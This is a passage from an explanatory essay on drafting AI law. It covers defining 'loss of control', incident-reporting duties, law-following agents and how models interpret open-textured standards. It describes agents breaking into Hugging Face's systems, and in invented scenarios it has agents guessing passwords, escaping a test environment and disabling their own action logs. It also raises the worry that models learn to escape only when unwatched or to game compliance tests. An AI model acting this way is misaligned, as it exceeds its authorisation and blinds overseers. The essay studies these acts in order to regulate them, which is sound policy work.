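Schuett proposes that legislators instead define the sources of a risk, such as a technique, a use or a capability, and combine them. His example is a law on police facial recognition systems that learn from labelled examples. This is far more precise than "AI", but each added element can only narrow a definition, and a police force could avoid this law by switching to a different technique.

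He also replies to people who would leave the definition of AI to the courts, saying that judges would then have to produce one that passed the same tests. That is true, but they would do it with real cases in front of them, which Hart thought was the advantage of waiting until a case like the toy car arose.

A legislature may not need to define AI. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) advises drafters to ask first whether a law's aims depend on covering AI specifically. A ban on deceptive sales practices can work equally well whether a person or a chatbot does the deceiving. Laws built around one technology can also become outdated. American telecommunications law developed around voice calls, and officials later found it hard to fit data networks into its categories. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) similarly argues that legislators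 do better when they identify precisely the harm and whoever is best placed to prevent it.

This advice works well for chatbot fraud but less well for AI agents that escape. Older hacking laws were written for people who mean to break in, and they fit poorly when an agent breaks in without being told to. A legislature that wants such escapes reported has to describe them in the law, even if it never uses the word "AI".

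### Telling judges how to read a general term

Legislators often attach examples to a general term. Sun, Parker and colleagues note in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) that drafting manuals recommend both examples and explicit exclusions to prevent disputes about borderline cases.

Examples can also narrow the term, because courts tend to assume that it covers only things like those on the list. In *McBoyle*, the statute listed cars, trucks and motorcycles before adding "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails", and the Supreme Court still excluded the aeroplane. After Enron, Congress made it a crime to destroy "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation. John Yates, a fisherman, was accused of having undersized fish thrown overboard to hide them from the authorities, and in 2015 the Court decided, five to four, that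 fish were not "tangible objects" under the law. A drafter can reduce this risk by choosing varied examples and stating that they don't limit the general words.

Whether a definition uses "means" or "includes" also affects how far courts can extend it. In *California SB 53* (2025), as archived by AGORA, "critical safety incident" means "any of the following" four events, so a court can't add a fifth, however closely it resembles the others.

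A legislature can instead list factors that a court must weigh, as SB 1047 would have done for reasonable care. SB 53 does this on a small scale, requiring judges to consider the chilling effect on other employees when they decide whether to grant a whistleblower a temporary injunction. Such a list stops judges from overlooking something important, but it adds little certainty if the legislature doesn't say how much each factor counts. American copyright law gives courts four factors for deciding whether copying is "fair use", but lawyers still often can't predict the result.

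A purpose clause states what the law is for. SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which might decide a close case. A judge unsure whether the July break-in demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk" could cite the legislature's finding that authorities need prompt warning of emerging risks. But she couldn't use the clause to ignore the words "causing death or bodily injury" in the part about loss of control. Purposes can also conflict. The same findings mention both alerting the public to serious risks and sparing smaller companies from burdens.

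### Changing who has to prove what

Under a rebuttable presumption, a court must reach a particular conclusion unless someone proves otherwise. This is most useful when one side holds the evidence. Under SB 53, once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A legislature could similarly require courts to presume that a developer lost control of an agent if the developer kept no record of what the agent did.

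Presumptions work badly when the fact that triggers them is weak evidence of what they presume. The EU's presumption about models trained with more than 10^25 operations has this weakness, because it will cover more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper.

Colorado combined a presumption with an open standard in its 2024 law on AI and discrimination. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the law requires developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care." As passed, it presumed that a developer had met this duty if it had carried out the law's more specific duties. The legislature then postponed the law's start until at least June 2026, so courts got no early chance to apply the presumption and the standard together.

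A safe harbour gives firmer protection. SB 53 lets California's emergency office designate a federal reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A developer that opts into the federal standard satisfies the state duty by meeting that standard, and breaks state law by failing to meet it. New York's law also provides for federal alternatives on incident reporting, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains.

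Companies value safe harbours because they know in advance what will protect them. But some will do only what the conditions require, as Enron's managers tried to do with the 3 per cent test, and the conditions may go out of date. A drafter can limit both problems by withholding protection from a company that knew its precautions weren't working.

A company that is still unsure could ask for an advance ruling. The US tax authority issues private rulings that generally bind it towards the taxpayer who asked, though other taxpayers can't cite them as precedents. Under the American law against bribing foreign officials, a company can describe a planned deal to the Justice Department, which has 30 days to reply. A favourable reply creates a presumption that the deal is lawful. Few companies have asked, probably because they would have to describe a doubtful plan to a prosecutor.

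AI developers would have the same worry, and might have changed the model before the ruling came. Rulings would be more useful on questions that keep coming up, such as whether the computing used to write training problems counts towards a threshold. If officials published the rulings without naming the developers who asked for them, other developers could use them too.

### Keeping the law current

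Sun and colleagues recommend that a statute fix only the outer boundary of a term and leave finer classifications to rules or guidance, which officials can update more easily. Congress can still give agencies this work after *Loper Bright* if it does so expressly, although Cavello and colleagues write that it no longer can.

If a legislature leaves a definition to an agency, the agency may not finish it. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A legislature can guard against this by writing a provisional definition that applies until the agency replaces it.

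Officials probably need to be able to both raise and lower a law's computing threshold, because better training methods are a reason to lower it and cheaper chips are a reason to raise it. Under the FRONTIER Act they could only raise it, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post on LessWrong, proposes letting them lower it instead.

An expiry date forces the legislature itself to reconsider a law. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), that draft's transparency and auditing duties and its freeze on state laws would all have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them. Ending them together was sensible, because the freeze might otherwise have outlasted the federal duties.

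But a deadline doesn't guarantee a considered decision. The federal ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress failed to renew it. Three years is also too short for courts to develop a standard, since they may need that long to decide a first appeal. A legislature that wants judges to do this should put expiry dates on the law's numbers but not on the standard.

Examples and exclusions suit conduct that legislators can partly foresee, presumptions suit facts that only the developer knows, and updating powers suit numbers that will become outdated. These devices do little to resolve disagreement over how much safety is worth. A list of factors, for instance, leaves a judge to settle it.

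### Three drafts of "loss of control"

Suppose a legislature wants developers to report any loss of control of an AI system within 72 hours. It could define the term in at least three ways:

- **Draft A, numbers and listed harms.** "Loss of control" means that a model trained with more than 10^26 operations does something that neither its developer nor its user authorised, and this causes death, bodily injury or more than $1 million in property damage.
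- **Draft B, an open standard.** "Loss of control" means that the people responsible for an AI system no longer have reasonable control over what it does.
- **Draft C, a standard with examples and a safe harbour.** "Loss of control" has the meaning in Draft B. It includes an AI system entering a computer without the owner's permission or disabling the monitoring of its own conduct, but these examples do not limit the general words. It does not include conduct that a user requested. A developer is not liable for failing to report an event if the event happened in a test that met a recognised containment standard, and the developer's controls ended it before it affected anyone else.

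Now consider four invented events, all involving models above the threshold:

- **The price list.** A company asks an agent to compare suppliers' prices. The agent guesses a password and copies a supplier's private price list. Nobody is hurt, but the supplier spends $30,000 checking its systems.
- **The short escape.** During a test, an agent finds a flaw and reaches another of the developer's own computers. An alarm shuts it down within four minutes.
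- **The fake shares.** A user tells an agent to sell pensioners shares in a company that doesn't exist, and it takes $3 million from them.
- **The missing log.** An agent working overnight turns off the program that records its actions, then finishes its work correctly.

| Event | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price list | Misses it | Leaves it for a court | Catches it |
| The short escape | Leaves it out | Leaves it for a court | Protects the developer if the test met the standard; otherwise leaves it for a court |
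| The fake shares | Leaves it out, because the user authorised the sales | Leaves it for a court | Leaves it out, because the user requested the sales |
| The missing log | Misses it | Leaves it for a court | Catches it |

Draft A is the easiest to apply, but it covers none of the four events. Leaving out the fake shares is right because fraud law already applies to the user, and leaving out the short escape does little harm. But the state would probably want to know about the other two events, one of which resembles the Hugging Face break-in on a small scale.

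Draft B could cover all four cases, depending on what "control" means. The company in the price list case could have stopped its agent at any moment if it had been watching. In the short escape, the developer lost control and regained it within four minutes. The user selling fake shares had complete control, while the developer, which presumably forbids fraud, had very little. In the missing log case, people could still have switched the agent off but couldn't see what it was doing. A court could sensibly decide what counts as control in each case after a year of argument, but a developer has only 72 hours to decide whether to report.

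Draft C settles most of these doubts but creates some new ones. Its example about monitoring might cover an agent that deleted old logs to free up disk space. Its exclusion for users' requests would cover a user who told the agent to switch off the monitoring, and it probably shouldn't. Somebody also has to write a containment standard for the safe harbour. But the general words can cover events that nobody listed, such as an agent that talks an employee into doing something the agent has no permission to do itself. Draft C does best overall on Schuett's tests, though it is the hardest of the three to read.

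### Wider words for reports than for punishments

Draft C would be too broad as a ground for punishment. The agent that turned off its log might have done so despite excellent precautions, and a fine for every such event would often punish bad luck.

A mistaken report does much less damage than a mistaken fine. Suppose writing and reading a report costs $10,000 in total, and early warning of a serious problem is worth $10 million. Reporting an event is then worthwhile if the chance that it is such a warning is greater than 1 in 1,000, whereas a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongdoing would not justify a large fine.

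*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses an even broader working definition of "incident", which includes events that could have caused harm but didn't. The paper doesn't claim that the definition is ready for practical use, and a legislature would have to narrow it, because almost any software error could have caused harm somewhere.

The FRONTIER Act largely separates reporting from punishment in this way. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of its four reporting triggers require no harm, while the government could suspend only models that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who wilfully violated a suspension order could go to prison for up to 10 years, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. By then, an official would have named the model and told the company what to stop, so the company would have fair notice even if the statute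 were unclear.

But under the bill, failing to report could cost a developer up to $1 million a day, which is a large penalty when the duty depends on an undefined phrase like "loss of control". The post interprets the phrase to cover any model that breaks out of its test environment, and recommends that the bill say so. Congress could also limit the penalty to developers that knew the facts and had no reasonable basis for thinking they didn't have to report them.

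Developers will interpret the duty narrowly if their reports can be used to punish them. To deal with this problem, aviation almost always gives immunity from discipline to people who promptly and voluntarily report near misses. An AI law could likewise bar regulators from using a promptly filed report to penalise the developer, but still let victims sue. The post also warns that developers under pressure to report fewer escapes might accidentally train models to escape only when nobody is watching. Immunity would reduce that pressure but wouldn't remove it.

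Reporting in stages makes broad wording easier for developers to comply with. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that have signed the EU's code of practice follow their first report with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A developer can therefore report an incident before it fully understands what happened.

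Incident reports could also help settle what a term means when few cases reach court. California's reporting form must include the reasons an incident qualifies as a critical safety incident. If the state published those reasons with its own responses, leaving out names and sensitive details, other developers could learn from them as privacy lawyers learn from the FTC's orders. SB 53 instead exempts the reports from California's public records law and requires only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in January 2027.

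## When AI systems must apply open-textured terms themselves

Engineers who discover a possible incident have days to decide what a reporting law means, but an AI agent that manages flats for a landlord may have less than a second to interpret a legal term. If a boiler breaks and the law requires "reasonable" notice before a repairer enters, the agent has to decide how many hours that is. If it sells the landlord's old fridge, it has to decide which flattering descriptions would amount to fraud, and courts will never review most decisions like these.

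Suppose agents face such questions 100,000 times a day. In the earlier break-even example, a rule became cheaper than a standard after 10,000 uses, and the agents would reach that number in under two and a half hours. This favours rules. But an agent can also interpret a standard far more cheaply than a lawyer can. If each use of the standard costs 10 cents and each use of the rule costs 1 cent, the break-even point becomes

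$9,000,000 / $0.09 = 100 million applications

which would take nearly three years. The formula also leaves out the cost of getting the law wrong. A careless letting agent misjudges the notice for a few tenants, but a widely used model could repeat the same mistake in every flat it manages.

In Kaplow's model, a standard suits the developers' own duties better, because there are few frontier developers and they release new models fairly rarely. A legislature could therefore require developers to take reasonable care and still set exact numbers, such as hours of notice, for the decisions that agents make most often.

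### Laws that bind only people

Legal scholars used to assume that computers could not apply words like "reasonable", so they imagined programmers translating a few statutes into code. Current models can read the statutes themselves. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) therefore proposes that developers build agents that refuse illegal actions, even when their users order them. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would do their users more harm than good.

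The law currently imposes duties on people, and on organisations that act through people, but not on AI agents. If an agent deceives a customer and nobody at the company intended this, nobody may have committed fraud. O'Keefe and his co-authors would make agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. They reply to the objection that an agent is only a tool by imagining a knife that could detect an imminent murder and retract its blade. They say it would be reasonable to require the knife to do so.

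Many legal duties also depend on a state of mind. O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest that courts could infer an AI agent's state of mind from its instructions, its training or the reasoning it writes as it works. One possible rule is that an agent "knows" whatever information someone gave it for the task. This would make the law easier to apply, but it could turn mistakes into crimes. The bank's agent that misread its instructions and moved $2 billion would count as knowing what the instructions said, whereas a person who misread them would not.

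O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that some participants feared law-following AI would distract attention from developers. Others thought that nobody could fairly decide whether an AI agent had broken the law without giving it some rights, such as a right to appeal. Hernandez Delgado (2025) examines in *The Law-Following AI Framework* whether the law can create an actor without making it a legal person.

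O'Keefe and his co-authors answer the first worry by placing duties on people too. One of their sample provisions would require developers to take reasonable care to ensure that their agents follow the law. Since that law includes negligence law, a developer would have to take reasonable care that its agent takes reasonable care. A court would then have to answer two uncertain questions instead of one.

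They make their strongest case about agents that work for governments. Officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, whether from conscience or from fear of prison, and an AI agent may have neither. Legal immunities often make it hard to sue the government afterwards. For private agents, they are unsure how much the law should require before release.

A developer could make a great deal of progress by getting AI agents to obey the law in plain cases, without settling every doubtful term. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need a theory of interpretation to classify what they were doing, because entering another company's systems without permission is plainly hacking.

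### How models judge what is reasonable

Whether agents can handle doubtful cases is partly an empirical question. Patel and colleagues, whose survey of 500 people showed how widely opinions on car safety spending vary, put the same 25 questions to 26 models from six companies. Each model answered each question 20 times with only a number. The researchers compared these numbers with the amounts the survey respondents had called reasonable.

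The models' answers differed detectably from people's on 23 of the 25 questions, but the gap was very large on only four. Some of the differences would matter a good deal in practice:

| What is a reasonable amount? | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
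| Car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Ban on an ex-employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues suggest that the models may lean towards governments and companies, though they did not design the questions to test this. They also found that the models' answers were slightly closer to those of men, white people, older people and people with degrees.

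The models' answers also differed from one another much less than people's did. When asked how much notice a landlord should give, the models nearly always answered 24 hours. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard like a rule, and worry that models could present one answer as the only correct one.

Some of these results may have a less troubling explanation. California law presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice, and federal law generally gives the government 90 days to remove an immigrant after a final order. The models may have been repeating statutes that most of the people surveyed had never read. If so, they were worse at imitating the public but perhaps better at following the law. This can't explain the answers on car safety, because no statute sets a share of profits.

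The test also differed from an agent's real work. An agent could look up the local law and consider the facts, such as whether the boiler was leaking gas. The researchers gave the models no facts and told them not to explain their reasoning. All the models dated from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may answer differently.

O'Keefe and colleagues' workshop report describes another study, on negligence. When people judged whether someone should have taken a precaution, they gave more weight to how common it was than to its cost and effectiveness, and so did models. An agent that copied ordinary people would therefore follow custom more closely than Hand's formula allows, and might have excused the owners of the *T.J. Hooper* for not having radios.

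Some scholars would hold AI systems to a different standard from people. Under one proposal that O'Keefe and colleagues mention, an AI system would count as unreasonable if it caused injuries more often than the average for all the people and machines doing the same activity. If that average were two injuries per million miles, a driverless car that caused three would fail. The test would become stricter as safer machines replaced human drivers. It would work well for driving, but not for catastrophes, which are too rare to calculate an average.

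Judges have also considered using models to work out what ordinary words mean. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He first thought consulting them was "positively ludicrous", but he ended up at "a pretty firm 'maybe'", as Patel and colleagues quote him. Their study is weak evidence on whether models can interpret words, because it tested judgments of amounts, not meanings.

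### Five readers of the same principles

AI companies already govern their models with open-textured language. In 2023 Anthropic published a "constitution" for its model Claude, a list of principles such as choosing the response less risky for humanity in the long run. In Constitutional AI, a training method, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a randomly chosen principle. A model then compares pairs of answers and judges which one fits a principle better. Developers train the final model on these judgments, so the judging model's interpretation of the principle shapes how the final model behaves.

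He and colleagues tested how much the result depends on which model judges. They turned Claude's 2023 principles into 56 commands and asked five openly available models whether the answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the commands, at least one model's judgment differed from the others' in more than half the conversations. For two of them, including one that required the answer to show "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 per cent.

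These figures probably exaggerate the problem in actual training. The original principles were written for choosing the better of two answers, which is often easier than deciding whether a single answer is good enough. Many of the conversations also had little to do with the principle in question. A cake recipe doesn't clearly show a desire to benefit humanity, but it doesn't show the opposite either, and the models had no agreed way to handle an irrelevant principle.

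He and colleagues then tried two remedies from law. They first gave the models instructions based on the methods judges use to interpret statutes. A narrow method keeps closely to the statute's words, as the magistrates apparently did when they decided that a chicken coop was not a vehicle. A broad method looks to the statute's purpose, as the appeal court did when it considered the damage that iron wheels do to roads. The researchers tried twelve such methods on the five commands that had caused the most disagreement. The models usually agreed more when they all had the same method than when they had none, though the size of the improvement varied by command.

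The second remedy was to rewrite the commands, as an agency might clarify a vague statute. One model judged each conversation twelve times, using a different method each time, while another model looked for wording that would make the verdicts agree. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the verdicts find that an answer complies, and the rest find that it doesn't, the entropy is

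H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when all twelve verdicts agree and 1 when they split six to six. An 11 to 1 split gives about 0.41.

Small edits greatly reduced disagreement. One command required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, and had an average entropy of 0.265. The revised version required only that answers not "promote or condone" them, and the average fell to 0.027. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions did not think the meaning had changed substantially.

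But the new command requires less. A cake recipe arguably violates the original command because it doesn't oppose torture, but it plainly complies with the revised one. A neutral answer about the history of torture would also be easier to defend under the new wording. He and colleagues accept that agreement between interpreters does not guarantee that they have found what the author meant. A legislature that let software clarify its statutes would need to check whether the software had weakened them to make them clearer.

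### A constitution without a court

A company's principles look like a statute and use the same kinds of words, but the institutions around them are very different.

| | A statute in a democracy | A company's principles for its model |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it? | Elected legislators | Company staff, sometimes with public advice |
| Who interprets unclear terms? | Independent courts | The company and its models |
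| What can outsiders study? | Published judgments and reasons | The principles, if the company publishes them, and perhaps some examples |
| What can someone do about a bad interpretation? | Appeal, or campaign for a new law | Complain to the company or switch to another |

Switching models helps only the customer. A tenant whose landlord uses an AI agent did not choose the model and may not know which one it is. If the model's developer decides that "reasonable notice" means 12 hours, the tenant could still sue the landlord, but few tenants would go to court over a few hours' notice. In practice, the developer would gain some of the residual lawmaking power that belongs to courts.

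Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that developers should design AI systems to comply with legal rules, use legal methods to interpret unclear instructions, and copy useful legal structures. For example, an employee who is unsure how far her authority extends may have to ask her employer, and an AI agent could do the same before spending a customer's money.

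Kolt and colleagues mainly argue that law has a legitimacy with the public that principles a company writes for its own product lack. Citizens disagree about what is right, but they have procedures for making laws and settling disputes over what the laws mean. Kolt and colleagues also point out that Claude's 2023 constitution contained conflicting values and gave little help in choosing between them, though they note that Anthropic tried to fix this in its 2026 revision.

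*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2025) proposes giving AI systems something like precedent. Members of the public would discuss specific cases and explain what a model should do in each, and developers would use these decisions to give content to general principles. Suppose a principle requires a model to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to identify the owner of an anonymous social media account. The participants might allow this for a bank tracing a fraudster but not for a man looking for his former wife. Later models could compare new requests with these two cases.

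This method lets people agree on the outcome of a case without agreeing on the reasons for it. One panel member might object to finding the former wife because she has a right to privacy, and another because she could get hurt. Caputo takes this idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls such results "incompletely theorized agreements".

An AI system still has to interpret precedents. A journalist who wants to identify an anonymous official who is spreading lies, for example, could be compared to either the bank or the former husband. Caputo accepts that comparing cases requires some view about which similarities matter, and suggests ranking the principles so that the more important ones can guide the comparison. He also warns that simply counting votes could leave minorities unprotected. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution,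 and the principles that survived were largely those with majority support.

### Objections to machines that always obey

Law is also an incomplete guide to good behaviour. It permits many cruel things, and some laws have required terrible ones. Kolt and colleagues therefore treat legal compliance as a minimum, and say that a well-designed system must not obey laws that support genocide or slavery. They are right, but somebody then has to decide which laws are bad enough to disobey, so developers would still have to choose values, though for far fewer decisions.

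An AI system that obeyed every law perfectly could cause trouble even if the laws were good, because legislators have often written laws on the assumption that officials would enforce them only some of the time. O'Keefe and colleagues' workshop report notes that European data protection law could operate quite differently if software enforced every provision automatically. A human driver might break the speed limit to get a dying passenger to hospital, and most people would be glad. An AI agent needs some equivalent of the necessity defence for such cases, and that defence is itself open-textured.

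An agent might also learn to pass tests of legal compliance while exploiting loopholes the tests don't cover. Kolt and colleagues suggest that experts should search for such failures directly, and that outsiders should be able to check a company's results. Outside checks seem more important than the choice of interpretive method, because a company could adopt all the methods judges use and still be the only one to decide whether its model had applied them properly. Publishing disputed cases and the reasons for each decision would at least let outsiders notice if the company treated similar cases differently.

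### A speed limit for one driver

In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted that technology would largely end the choice between rules and standards. A legislature would state a general goal, such as safe and efficient driving. Software would predict which conduct best served that goal and send each person a precise instruction, which Casey and Niblett called a "microdirective". For example, a driver might see a speed limit on her dashboard that accounted for her experience, the rain and the time of day. The limit would give her the certainty of a rule and fit her situation as well as a standard could.

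They were right that advance answers would become easy to get. Anyone can now ask a chatbot how much notice a landlord should give and get a number in seconds. There is much weaker evidence that these answers are good enough to act as law. The models in Patel and colleagues' study gave nearly uniform numbers, but they were given no facts that might call for different ones, so it can't show whether models would tailor their answers sensibly. A study by He and colleagues found that different models often applied the same words differently, so the driver's instructions could depend on who had made her car.

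A precise instruction gives people certainty only if courts will honour it. Unlike a tax authority's private ruling, a chatbot's answer binds nobody, so a landlord who relied on it could still lose in court. Courts could change this by treating a model's answer as strong evidence of what was reasonable, but the model's developer would then be helping to decide what the law requires.

Prediction also requires relevant data. Software can learn safe speeds from millions of journeys, and how courts treat landlords from a great many disputes. The workshop's participants discussed having agents decide whether an action was legal by predicting how courts would rule, which could work for many everyday questions. But a model that had to predict what a California court would count as "evading the control" of a developer under SB 53 would have almost no relevant rulings to learn from, so its answer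 would be closer to a first interpretation than to a forecast.
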